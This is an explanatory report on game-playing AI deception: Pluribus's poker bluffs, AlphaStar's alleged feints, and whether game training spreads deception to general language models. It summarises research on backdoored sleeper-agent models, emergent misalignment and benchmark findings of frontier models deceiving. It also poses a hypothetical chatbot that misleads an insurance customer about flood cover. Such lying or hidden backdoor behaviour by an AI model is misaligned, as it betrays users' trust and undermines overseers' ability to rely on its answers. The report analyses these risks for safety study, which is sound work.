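# Why bluffing by narrow game agents differs from game training of general models

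## The argument and its terms

Computer programs have learned to mislead opponents at poker, StarCraft II, Diplomacy and several other games. The best-known of these programs can each play only one game. More recently, researchers have had large language models, the systems behind chatbots, play games of this kind too, and those same models answer questions, write code and advise people. One argument in AI safety holds that deception learned in a game might spread to a language model's other tasks, whereas a poker program has no other tasks for it to spread to.

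Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook built the poker program Pluribus for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em and announced it in July 2019, after it had beaten leading professionals. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of systems that have learned to deceive, describes a hand in which Pluribus did not hold the best cards. It made a large bet of the sort that normally indicates a strong hand, and the other players folded. A caption in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) calls the play "a massive bluff".

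Suppose a company trains a chatbot on the same game, with a reward for winning chips, and the chatbot learns to make the same bet on the same weak cards. A month later, an insurer is using it to answer customers, and one asks whether a policy covers flood damage. The honest answer is no, but giving it may lose the sale.

The second scene is invented, but its elements are real. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, note that language models already interact with millions of people in customer support, education and healthcare. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports training such models on games in which some players must hide who they are. This raises the question of whether training on poker makes the model's answer about the flood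 less honest, and why nobody needs to ask this about Pluribus.

### Games, models and training

A *bluff* is a move or statement in a game that signals a stronger position than the player has. Pluribus's bet was a bluff that misled through action, not through a false statement about its cards. A *feint* is a show of force in one place meant to draw the opponent away from another. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft II, learned to feint by sending troops towards an area it was not going to attack.

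A *strategy*, or policy, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. Part of a poker strategy might be "With these cards in this seat, bet big one time in five and otherwise fold." Pluribus developed its strategy largely through *self-play*, in which a system improves by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. It played against six copies, and it balances its bets over every hand it could hold so that they do not reveal its cards.

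Pluribus and AlphaStar are *narrow agents*, systems whose inputs and outputs are limited to one game or task. A *general model* is a language model trained on broad text and then used for many tasks with one set of weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). GPT-4, for example, has played a killer in a text-based murder game and has also run ChatGPT. *Assistant work* means answering, advising, coding and acting for users who expect honesty. The question about flood cover is an example of assistant work.

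Developers first train a general model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, including textbooks, customer-service manuals, con artists' patter, detective novels and poker forums. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers then use *fine-tuning*, which is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data or tasks, such as a few thousand sample conversations in which an assistant replies helpfully. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces outputs that earn rewards, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make similar outputs more likely. The reward may come from human reviewers who pick the better of two answers, or from something a computer can check, like a passed software test or a won game. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),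 improvements in general models come increasingly from these later stages.

Game training happens in the same phase as the training that turns the model into an assistant, and it adjusts the same weights. Park and colleagues point out that assistant training can itself favour plausible and convincing outputs over honest ones, since reviewers reward what looks right to them. The chatbot in the second scene might therefore be less than honest about floods even if it had never played poker, so attributing the dishonesty to poker requires a comparison with a similar model that never played.

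### Deception with and without belief

Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive when it systematically leads others into false beliefs "as a means to accomplish some outcome other than the truth". Pluribus easily meets this definition. Its large bets on weak hands regularly lead opponents to overrate its cards, and the pattern exists because it wins chips. The definition applies whether or not a poker program believes anything. Park and colleagues chose it because they regard it as an open question whether AI systems literally have beliefs and goals, and they did not want work on the risks to wait for an answer.

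A *lie* is narrower. It is a statement that the speaker represents as false, made so that the listener will believe it. This is close to the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which requires the liar to make a statement, in words or other conventional signs. Someone who fakes a limp deceives without lying. A big bet looks more like the limp than like a sentence, because it conventionally means "I put in this many chips", which is true.

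The other condition that matters is belief, which is hard to pin down in language models. The judging instructions in *Did you lie?* (2026) count a statement as a lie only if the assistant believed it was false when making it, so an honest mistake is not a lie, but an accidentally true statement can be. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) accepts that a model that believes nothing cannot lie. It asks the model about a fact in a neutral setting, repeats the question three times, adds two related questions, and credits the model with a belief only if the answers agree. *Telling FIBS* (2026) offers several alternative criteria, one of which credits a model with a belief when it has done well on training text that it could not have predicted without learning the fact. A sceptic about machine belief can reject all of these working rules and still use the definition in Park and colleagues' survey.

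| Case | Deception, in Park and colleagues' sense | Lie | Permitted by the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluribus bets big on weak cards | Yes | No, it makes no statement | Yes |
| AlphaStar feints | Yes | No, it makes no statement | Yes |
| GPT-4, playing a killer in the game *Hoodwinked*, claims to have been in the bathroom | Yes | Yes, if it represents the claim as false | Yes |
| A chatbot repeats a popular myth because its training text does | Yes | No, if it represents the myth as true | No |
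| A chatbot says that the policy covers floods while it represents the opposite | Yes, if this is a pattern that serves some other end | Yes | No |

The last column concerns *sanctioned deception*, which is deception that the rules or the developer permit in a given setting, such as a bluff at poker. Some philosophers define lying in a way that excludes some permitted falsehoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Thomas Carson's case of two hardened negotiators who misstate their limits and expect each other to do so. On his account neither is lying, because neither vouches for what he says. For simplicity, this report treats whether a statement is a lie and whether it is permitted as separate questions, so the killer in *Hoodwinked* is lying even though the game allows it.

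The comparison between the two kinds of player also starts to weaken at that row of the table. A narrow poker agent can deceive only through its moves. Language models play many of their games by talking, and they often deceive in those games by saying false things, which an assistant must not do. A chatbot that learns only when to raise in poker has practised something less like lying than one that learns to deny a murder in a game.

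### Four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A narrow agent's bluff maps the situations of one game to the actions of that game, so it has no use elsewhere.
2. A general model's bluff comes from weights that also do assistant work.
3. Rewarding the bluff can change those weights in ways that affect the model's honesty as an assistant.
4. So the risk that game deception will spread to assistant work appears only when one general model learns both.

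*Transfer* is an effect of training in one setting on behaviour in another. It isn't always harmful. After the social-games project trained models on other games, the share of their Spyfall speeches that cited specific evidence rose from 1% to 21%, even though Spyfall was not in the training set.

The notation for strategies shows why the two cases differ. In Pluribus's strategy π(a | s), the situation s is always a state of a poker hand and the action a is always a fold, a call or a bet, so s can never be a question about flood cover. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) makes the same point about Solly, an agent that deceives elite human players in the bidding game Liar's Poker. The paper finds that Solly's deception is inseparable from the game's fixed set of legal bids, its known hand sizes and the challenge that settles a disputed bid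 against the players' actual hands. It finds no such structure in deception outside the game.

For a language model, s can be any text, a is the text that follows, and the whole function depends on one set of weights θ, so the strategy is π_θ(a | s). A training step that rewards a bluff changes θ slightly, to θ′, and the model then uses θ′ for the insurance question too. This is nearly true by definition. How far the insurance answer moves, and in which direction, is an empirical question, and the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

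Starace and colleagues summarise two experiments that suggest different answers to whether training a model to bluff in games would change its behaviour in other settings. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The models learned to do both, so a single model can behave well or badly depending on a cue. A model could similarly learn to bluff at the card table without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Betley and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes, and it went on to behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. This is the standard example of *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example.

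Neither experiment involves games. Secretly adding a security hole to a user's program is a betrayal, unlike bluffing between consenting players, and this difference may matter a good deal to what a model learns. One possible reason involves the *persona*, a character that a language model can enact, whose traits go together. The helpful assistant is one persona, and a swindler in a novel is another. Rewarding bluffing might strengthen a persona like the swindler, who would also mislead a customer, or it might strengthen an assistant who happens to play cards well.

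Another idea is the *representation*, a pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes something, such as whether a statement is false. *Among Us* (2025), a study of language models in the game of that name, reports that simple detectors trained on the internal activity of models instructed to act dishonestly also worked very well on deceptive statements in other settings. If a model uses the same pattern for table talk and for lying to customers, a reward that strengthens it in one setting could plausibly strengthen it in the other.

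The word "only" in the conclusion, premise 4, is also a weak spot. The first three premises give a reason to worry about general models and a reason not to worry that Pluribus itself will start misleading customers, but they do not rule out other ways game research could lead to deceptive products. Park and colleagues reject the idea that narrow systems are safe to leave alone, because the know-how behind them can be used in later systems.

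### Weights, ability and disposition

Part of that disagreement comes from using the word "transfer" for several different things. One is reuse of the trained weights, where someone copies the file and puts it to another use. Nobody can usefully do this with a poker strategy, but it is normal with a general model, since the company sells the same network that played the games. Starace and colleagues are not quite consistent about a language model fine-tuned for the hidden-role game Werewolf. They write that the training process would transfer even if the specific weights would not, yet in rating the scale of possible harm they treat the same model as deployable in any text chat. The second judgement seems better, because a Werewolf model may be bad at fraud but can hold a conversation with a stranger, which Solly cannot.

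The *ability* to deceive is a separate matter, and general models have a good deal of it before anyone trains them on a game. Taylor and Bergen (2025) start from the finding that language models deceive effectively when prompted to. Game training may add to this ability, though perhaps less than the scores suggest. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, the trained model's win rate in hidden roles rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma-3-27B but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B. The paper interprets this as deception that had adapted to the training opponent. A skill that fails against a different language model may not work on an insurance customer either.

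The argument requires a change in *disposition*, the tendency to act in a certain way across situations, as distinct from the ability to do so. A locksmith, for example, can open most front doors but has no tendency to burgle houses. Models differ a great deal in their disposition to deceive. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one player holds private information and faces pressure to deny having it, with no instruction to deceive. Every frontier model tested deceived at least sometimes, at rates from 6% to 100%. Within two model families, the more capable versions were at least as deceptive as the weaker ones.

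A disposition can vary from one setting to another, however. *When Agents Lie* found that the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. A LessWrong post, *models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, makes a related distinction about assistants that oversell their work and then act abashed when caught. It separates behaving in ways that look dishonest from being dishonest, and raises the question of what kind of training signal would turn the first into the second. High deception rates inside a game are therefore little evidence of how a model would treat the insurance customer. To learn whether the game training did harm, one would have to measure the model's honesty in assistant work before and after it, and compare any change with the change in a copy given the same amount of harmless training.

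## How Pluribus learned to bluff and why its bluffs stay in poker

Pluribus is a good first test of the premise that a narrow agent's bluff has no use outside its game, because its strategy involves no neural network, only a very large table of probabilities and a procedure for refining them during a hand. A much smaller poker game shows where such probabilities come from and why some of them lead a player to bet on a losing card.

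### Bluffing with three cards

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a version of poker small enough to solve on paper, and researchers have since trained language models on it. The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King, and the King is highest. Ann and Bob each put one chip into the pot (the ante) and take one card, and the third card stays face down. Ann acts first and can either check, which adds nothing to the pot, or bet one more chip. If she bets, Bob either folds and gives up the pot or calls by matching her chip, and after a call the higher card wins. If she checks, Bob can also check, and the higher card wins the two antes, or he can bet, and Ann has to fold or call.

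Nobody should fold a King or call a bet with a Jack. Ann shouldn't bet a Queen, since Bob would fold a Jack and call with a King. It is harder to decide whether to bet a Jack. A Jack loses every showdown, so the bet can win only if the other player folds a Queen.

Game theorists solve games like this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a strategy for each player such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. In the equilibria of Kuhn's game, Ann bets a Jack with probability b and a King with probability 3b, where b is at most 1/3 because 3b can't exceed 1. She gets the two cards equally often, so one in four of her bets is a bluff.

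To see why it is one in four, suppose that Ann has bet and Bob is holding the Queen, which beats a Jack and loses to a King. The pot contains three chips, the two antes and Ann's bet, and calling costs him one. His expected result from calling is

¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0,

which is exactly what he gets by folding, counting from the moment he has to decide. If Ann bluffed more often than this, Bob should call with every Queen. If she bluffed less often, he should fold every Queen.

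Bob calls with a Queen one time in three, which makes Ann indifferent between betting and checking her Jack. If she checks, she loses her one-chip ante whatever Bob has. If she bets and Bob has the King, he calls and she loses two chips. If he has the Queen, she loses two chips one time in three and wins one chip two times in three, for an average of zero. The Queen and the King are equally likely, so betting the Jack yields an average of (−2 + 0) / 2 = −1, the same as checking.

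Ann can set b to zero, never bet, and still do as well as anyone can against a good opponent, but Bob has to bluff. In equilibrium, when Ann checks, he bets every King and one Jack in three, and he wins 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. If he stops betting Jacks and changes nothing else, his bet after a check always means a King. If Ann then folds every Queen to a bet and bets all her own Kings, Bob's average gain of 1/18 becomes an average loss of 1/18. No single bluff earns Bob anything, because he loses one chip on average whether he bets a Jack or checks it. The gain from bluffing comes on other hands, when he bets a King and Ann calls with a Queen.

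This derivation represents Bob's view of Ann's bet with a single accurate number, the 1/4, and needs no theory of either player's mind. Ann could announce her strategy before the game without helping Bob.

### Learning from regret

Nobody can solve six-player Texas hold'em by hand. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes how a computer can approximate a good strategy instead. The method is a form of *counterfactual regret minimization*, which keeps a running total for every action in every situation and makes actions with high totals more likely.

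The program starts by playing at random, with copies of itself in all six seats. For each practice hand it picks one player whose strategy it will update. When the hand is over, it goes back through that player's decisions and works out what each of the other available actions would have earned. It can do this because it holds the strategies of everyone at the table, so it can simulate how the others would have replied. Let v(a) be the value of taking action a in situation s, and let v be the value of the player's current mixture of actions, the sum of π(a | s) × v(a) over all of them. The update is then

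R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + v(a) − v.

The total R(s, a) is the "regret" for that action. It is positive if the player would have done better over past hands by choosing a than by playing as it did. The next time the situation comes up, the program chooses among the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals:

π(a | s) = R⁺(s, a) / Σ R⁺(s, a′),

where R⁺ is R if R is positive and zero otherwise. If no total is positive, it chooses at random. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, credit this rule, called regret matching, to Hart and Mas-Colell in 2000.

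Kuhn's game shows how the rule produces a bluff. This example uses averages, whereas Pluribus's version samples individual hands. Ann holds the Jack, and both players act at random. If she bets, Bob folds half the time and she wins one chip, and he calls half the time and she loses two, so v(bet) = −0.5. If she checks, Bob checks half the time and she loses one chip. The other half he bets, and Ann either folds or calls at random, losing 1.5 chips on average, so v(check) = −1.25. Her current mixture is worth −0.875. The regret for betting rises by 0.375 and the regret for checking falls by 0.375, so the next time Ann holds a Jack she bets with certainty.

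One pass is enough for the method to find the bluff, because a random opponent folds far too often. But Bob's strategy changes too. When he holds a Queen against a player who bets Jacks and Kings equally often, he breaks even by calling and loses his ante by folding. His regret for calling rises and he begins to call, so Ann's bet with the Jack loses two chips each time he does. The running total for that bet falls, Ann bluffs less, Bob's calls become less profitable, and so on. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average of all these strategies provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, with Ann betting one Jack for every three Kings.

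The proof doesn't extend to six players. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge this and also doubt that an equilibrium would be the right target, because if each player picks a different equilibrium, their combined strategies may not form one. They aimed instead for a program that beats strong humans in practice. The learning process is the same, though, and includes no examples of human play or instructions to bluff.

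### From three cards to a full table

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear on the table over four rounds of betting. By the last round, about 2.4 billion card situations differ in ways that could matter. In the no-limit version, a player may bet any whole-dollar amount from $100 to $10,000. According to Facebook AI (2019), storing a regret total for every action at every decision point would take more bytes than there are atoms in the universe.

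Brown and Sandholm therefore trained Pluribus on a simplified game. At each decision, it considers between one and 14 raise sizes, which they chose by hand after looking at the sizes earlier versions had used. After the first betting round, it also sorts card situations into 200 groups per round and treats all members of a group alike. A ten-high straight and a nine-high straight, for instance, might share a group. Each entry in the table belongs to one group of cards and one sequence of bets. The simplified game has about 665 million betting sequences, and Brown and Sandholm report that training reached only about 414 million of them.

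Two shortcuts sped up training further. Random play at the start produces misleading regrets, so the program shrank the early regret totals during the first 400 minutes. Later, in 95% of the passes, it skipped most actions whose totals were already extremely negative. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours (a core hour is one processor core working for an hour). Brown and Sandholm estimate that renting this much computing would cost about $144. They call the resulting table the *blueprint* strategy.

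Pluribus normally plays straight from the blueprint only in the first round. After that, it uses the blueprint as a rough guide and computes a finer strategy for the current hand, which takes between 1 and 33 seconds. With several players still in the hand, it can't calculate all the way to the end, so it looks a few moves ahead and needs to know what the positions there are worth. A chess program can give such a position a score, but in poker the score depends on how everyone will play from then on, which in turn depends on how the searching player has been playing.

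Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors. If a program assumes that its opponent will always choose each option a third of the time, every choice looks equally good, so the program might settle on rock forever, and a real opponent would switch to paper. Pluribus avoids this by letting each remaining player, itself included, choose among four ways of playing out the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint. Each of the others multiplies the blueprint's probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five and scales down the rest to fit. A lopsided strategy scores badly because the simulated opponents can switch to whichever continuation does best against it.

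There are 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. During its search, Pluribus keeps a probability for each pair and each player, as an outside observer would estimate it from the betting so far. It works out what it would do with every pair it might have, balances its actions across the whole set, and only then looks up the action for its real cards. Brown explained in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that if the program bet only on good hands, opponents would know to fold.

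Hernandez (2019), in *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually*, describes one of these bluffs. Pluribus had the ace and two of clubs, not a strong starting hand, and raised to $250. Two players called. The first three shared cards were the jack of spades, the five of diamonds and the king of clubs, which gave Pluribus no pair. It bet $800, and only Linus Loeliger stayed in. The three of hearts then left Pluribus needing a four for a straight. It bet $2,400 and Loeliger called again. The last card was the eight of spades. Pluribus had nothing but an ace, and it bet all its remaining chips, $6,550. Loeliger, who had a pair of kings and would have won, folded.

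Loeliger faced the same kind of decision as Bob with the Queen, but for more money. The pot held $7,200 before the last bet, so he had to pay $6,550 for a chance at $13,750. Calling would break even if about 32% of such bets were bluffs, and Pluribus's bet would break even if opponents folded a little under half the time. These rough figures simplify the hand, but they show why a bet that looks reckless with an ace and a two can be part of a sound strategy. Pluribus also makes the same bet with hands that beat a pair of kings, so Loeliger couldn't tell whether this one was a bluff.

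### Twenty thousand hands

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In one, a single copy played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the other, the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies.

| Match | Hands | Pluribus's average win (mbb/game) | Standard error | p-value |
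|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

One mbb/game is a thousandth of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a compulsory opening bet, $100 in these matches, so 48 mbb/game is $4.80 per hand. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* reports the result as about $480 per 100 hands, which Brown describes there as roughly the margin elite professionals hope for against weaker players.

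Luck can outweigh skill over 10,000 hands, so the developers used a statistical correction that subtracts an estimate of how lucky the cards were. Even so, the measured win rate of 48 mbb/game is slightly less than twice its standard error, so the plausible range runs from about zero to nearly 100. The match is decent evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents, but it gives only a rough idea of how much better. Loeliger later played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and, according to Facebook AI, lost by 5 mbb/game with a standard error of 10, which is indistinguishable from breaking even.

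Both matches measured only winnings, so the evidence about bluffing comes from individual hands and the players' accounts. Jason Les, one of the 13 professionals, told Hernandez that playing the program felt hopeless, and according to the article he repeatedly fell for its bluffs. Elias thought its main strength was consistently mixing its actions at random, which people try to do but mostly can't.

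Unlike a human hustler, Pluribus has no procedure for watching a particular opponent and adjusting. Its strategy is fixed, so it treats an opponent who always folds just like one who never does, and it has no information about who is in which seat. Brown and Sandholm point out that the five copies in the second format couldn't gang up on the human, because none of them could tell which opponents were copies. Pluribus also learned nothing from the matches, and its blueprint was the same after it won Loeliger's chips as before.

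### What the table could do with an email

Suppose a company's purchasing manager wants Pluribus to answer a supplier who has written, "Our best price for 500 chairs is $40,000, and another buyer is interested." The supplier may be bluffing, and the manager wants to bluff back.

To find an entry in the blueprint, the program needs a sequence of poker bets and the number of a card group, and the supplier's email contains neither. Each entry is a set of probabilities for folding, calling and raising by certain fractions of the pot, and none of those actions is a reply to a supplier. The search procedure doesn't help either, because it simulates the rest of a hand under the rules of poker, and no such rules specify what a supplier may write next.

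Pluribus generalises within poker. It applies what it learns about one hand to the others in the same group, and if an opponent bets $150 when the blueprint covers only $100 and $200, the program can treat the bet as one of those or run a new search that includes $150. But it measures similarity by the strength of cards and the size of bets, and by that measure no poker hand is closer to the email than any other. Its generalisation may also have limits within poker. Each player started every practice hand with $10,000, so the blueprint has no entries for the much larger bets that are possible when everyone starts with $50,000.

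Someone could write a translator that treats the supplier's price as a bet, the manager's budget as the hidden cards, and the rival buyer as another player who has raised. The program would then return something like "raise by the size of the pot", and the translator would turn this into a sentence about chairs. All the system's knowledge of negotiation would be in the translator. The program's probabilities would likely be wrong too, because they come from adding up chips in a game where a call leads to a showdown and the next hand starts afresh, while a buyer whose bluff fails has to deal with the same supplier next month.

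The method can move to a new setting. Facebook AI says the techniques are not specific to poker, and Scientific American's *Humans Fold* lists cybersecurity, financial trading and business negotiations among the hoped-for uses. Companies that Sandholm founded have licensed much of the underlying code. To use the method on the chairs, someone would have to write down the possible moves, what each side knows and what each outcome is worth, then run self-play again from random moves. If bluffing worked in that game, the new table would contain bluffs, and they would be the same even if Pluribus had never played poker.

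Even the method behind Pluribus might not work in negotiation, which consists largely of communication. Facebook AI warns that the approach may fail in some settings with several parties, and notes that poker gives players little opportunity to communicate or collude.

This result depends less on the use of a table than it might seem. According to the slides *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, by Brown, Lerer and colleagues, every leading poker program of the previous seven years had used tables, while theirs used a neural network instead. A network can recognize similar hands without a programmer grouping them, and the slides describe the method as easier to apply to other games. But a network trained this way on poker still receives cards and bets and returns poker actions, so it could interpret the supplier's email no better than the blueprint could.

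When Pluribus updates its regret for betting with an ace and a two after a particular sequence of bets, it changes one table entry, which other hands in the same group share. The update affects the rest of the strategy only through the game, because opponents who face more bluffs in that spot will come to call more often. A language model has no separate entries that would confine an update in this way.

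So the first premise holds for Pluribus, because the program can do nothing except play poker. Its play could spread only through people. Pluribus often opens a round of betting after just calling in the previous one, which professionals had usually considered a mistake. *Humans Fold* suggests that people can learn from such choices, though what they learned would apply to poker.

### Does the program lie?

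Brown describes bluffing as a calculation. "It's really about math," he told Hernandez, after describing the popular idea that a bluffer needs to look into the other person's eyes. Futurism quotes him telling The Verge that the program "doesn't see bluffing as deceptive" and picks whatever will make the most money in the situation. Popular Science says, in the reporter's words, that the program doesn't see bluffing as a lie.

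He is clearly right about lying, since Pluribus makes no statements. The remark about deception is harder to assess, partly because "doesn't see" could suggest that the program has considered the matter and reached a view. The running totals record chips, so a bluff raises them only because the opponent's fold was worth something, not because the opponent formed a false belief. In the *Noam Brown* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brown says much the same about putting opponents in difficult positions. The programs are designed only to maximize expected winnings, and doing so tends to make opponents uncomfortable.

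The best evidence against Brown's remark is that Pluribus tracks how likely an outsider would think it is to hold each possible hand. The program therefore represents something like another player's belief, as well as its own actual hand. When it went all in against Loeliger, it could compute how unlikely an ace and a two would seem. But the outsider is imaginary, knows Pluribus's strategy, and reasons perfectly from the betting. The same outsider stands in for every opponent, and it can have beliefs only about which two cards somebody holds. This is a very limited model of a person, though it is a little more than Brown's remark allows for.

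He also simplifies when he says that the program picks the most profitable action in each situation. In Kuhn's game, betting the Jack and checking it are worth the same, and the benefit of bluffing comes on the hands when the player has a King. Even the arithmetic doesn't fit well with the motive people naturally read into a single bluff, which is to trick this opponent out of this pot.

Pluribus still deceives in Park and colleagues' sense, which doesn't depend on what a program represents. But the false beliefs it causes are unusual, because a player who knew exactly how often it bluffs would be right on average and wrong only about particular hands, and would still have to call its bets to find out which. The customer who asks a chatbot about flood cover expects a true answer and isn't weighing the odds of a bluff, so a lie would succeed because of her trust.

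## What AlphaStar and CICERO learned from a single game

Pluribus is an easy case for the first premise because its strategy is a table whose entries refer only to poker. Neural networks are harder because a trick learned in one situation may affect what the network does in others. AlphaStar, from 2019, and CICERO, which Meta built for the board game Diplomacy in 2022, both used neural networks to play a single game well. They are a useful test of whether a narrow agent's deception stays in its game once the agent has learned its own representations.

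### How AlphaStar learned StarCraft

In StarCraft II, each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for buildings and soldiers. Both sides act at the same time, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Players see enemy units only when their own units are near enough, so they send out scouts to learn what the opponent is building. Because armies can be hidden, players can mislead each other about them, as poker players can about their private cards.

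Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar's inputs and outputs in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The main input is a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with the type, owner, health and position of each. Enemy units out of sight do not appear on the list. The network also receives a coarse map and some totals, such as its current resources. It outputs an order that specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking again. There are about 10²⁶ possible orders at each step.

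Pluribus started from random play. That would have failed in StarCraft, where an agent issues thousands of orders before anyone wins and random orders almost never produce a working army. DeepMind therefore began with imitation, training the network on 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% to predict each player's next order from what had happened so far. After further training on 16,000 games won by stronger players, the imitating network was already better than 84% of human players.

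Reinforcement learning came next. The network received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and training made it more likely to repeat orders from stretches of play that went better than expected. Training also penalised it for drifting too far from the human-like play it had started with.

An agent that practises only against itself can cycle through the same strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. To avoid this, DeepMind trained 12 agents in a *league* that also included frozen copies of their earlier versions. Three *main agents* trained to beat every opponent, three *main exploiters* focused on beating the main agents, and six *league exploiters* trained to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

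In half of its games, a main agent met a past player with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is its chance of beating that player and p is a constant. With p = 2, it would meet a player it beats 50% of the time 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time (0.25 against 0.01). The main agent would therefore play often against an exploiter that kept winning with one trick, until the trick stopped working. Bob's extra calls had the same effect on Ann's bluffs in Kuhn's poker.

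After 44 days of this training, DeepMind entered the agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. They ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server. Scientific American reports that they won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents.

### Three races, three networks

StarCraft players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with its own units and strategies. Vinyals and colleagues trained a separate policy for each race from the imitation stage onwards. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* confirms that each of the three agents is a single neural network. When the Protoss agent learned a trick, that did not itself change the Zerg agent's weights. The league matched agents of different races, so the Zerg agent could learn to defend against the trick, but only by facing opponents that used it.

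The network for a race such as Protoss uses the same weights against all three races and on every map. One training step can change its orders in many positions at once, unlike an update to Pluribus's table. Some of what the networks learned carried over to unfamiliar opponents. The main agents improved against agents that followed particular human strategies and that DeepMind had kept out of their training.

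The test did not show how well the agents would have played on unfamiliar maps. Blizzard, the game's publisher, changed the official map selection a few weeks beforehand. DeepMind played the agents on the four maps that remained and did not retrain them for the other three.

Such a network may encode information about hidden armies, but it can receive only StarCraft observations, such as lists of units, and issue only StarCraft orders. It cannot read the supplier's email about 500 chairs. An engineer could keep the middle layers and attach new ones for reading and writing, but those would need training on emails. A habit of sending decoys would also be a pattern over units and map positions, with no obvious counterpart in a sentence about price. Vinyals and colleagues claim that their training methods are widely applicable, but they don't claim this for the trained networks. The first premise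 therefore holds for AlphaStar's network as well as for Pluribus's table, although AlphaStar has representations and Pluribus has none.

### Did AlphaStar feint?

The usual evidence that AlphaStar learned to deceive is one sentence in *AI Deception* (Park et al.). The paper says that AlphaStar's game data show effective feints, and that such abilities helped it defeat 99.8% of active players. For the feints, it cites Kelsey Piper's Vox article of 24 January 2019, *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*.

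The agents with the 99.8% ranking came in the autumn after Piper's article. Piper was writing about a demonstration of a preliminary AlphaStar, which had beaten two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz and Dario Wünsch, in all ten of their games the previous December. That version played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map, and did not have to move a camera. According to DeepMind's October post, the later agents' league started afresh from imitation and did not reuse agents from earlier experiments, so they inherited no weights from the version in Piper's article. Even if the early version feinted regularly, that would not show that feints helped the later one climb the rankings.

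DeepMind's own accounts don't settle the matter. Vinyals and colleagues analyse rankings, win rates and the mix of units, but not feints. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, describes agents that sacrificed two Oracles, a kind of flying unit, to disrupt an opponent's workers and economy. Such a raid may draw defenders from elsewhere, but it is a real attack, and an opponent who believes the workers are in danger is right. The announcement also reports that early agents favoured risky rushes, some with Dark Templars, soldiers that an opponent cannot see without special detectors. These rushes, which agents abandoned later in training, relied on concealment and surprise, not on false attacks.

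Professional players said that AlphaStar surprised them, and Wünsch told DeepMind that it had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* quotes the AI researcher Vanessa Volz, who doubted that AlphaStar had out-thought its opponents. In some games it built unusually large numbers of certain units, and it might merely have been "out-surprising" players who had never faced that approach. An unfamiliar strategy can cause a player to misjudge the position even when no move is meant to mislead.

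DeepMind published AlphaStar's replays, so anyone can look for feints, but a replay shows only movements. Suppose eight soldiers walk towards the enemy's northern base and turn back while the main army attacks in the south. They may have been a decoy, a scouting party, or a real attack that AlphaStar abandoned when it saw the defences. Wünsch praised its judgment of when to engage and disengage, and a player with good judgment often turns back.

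One could test for a feint by restarting the game from the same position many times. If the southern attack succeeds mainly when the defenders go north, the eight soldiers are helping by drawing them away. If the network also stops sending the soldiers when the opponent can't see them, that is what one would expect of a decoy. The Nature paper reports no such results.

Training could certainly have taught AlphaStar to feint. During training, a program with access to both players' observations estimated the chance of winning. When an opponent's army marched the wrong way, the estimate would tend to rise, and training would make the orders that came before it more likely. AlphaStar could also have learned to feint more simply, by imitation, because human players feint and the network learned to predict their orders. Either way, AlphaStar would not need to represent what its opponent believes.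 *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* calls this kind of deception "model-free", meaning that an agent learns it by trial and error, and contrasts it with deception that targets another agent's process of inference.

A diversion counts as deception in Park and colleagues' sense if training kept it because it misled opponents, but not if it happened to confuse someone once. AlphaStar probably learned some deceptive diversions, since they are useful and it saw many human examples. The published evidence is too thin to show how often it used them or whether they mattered much to its ranking.

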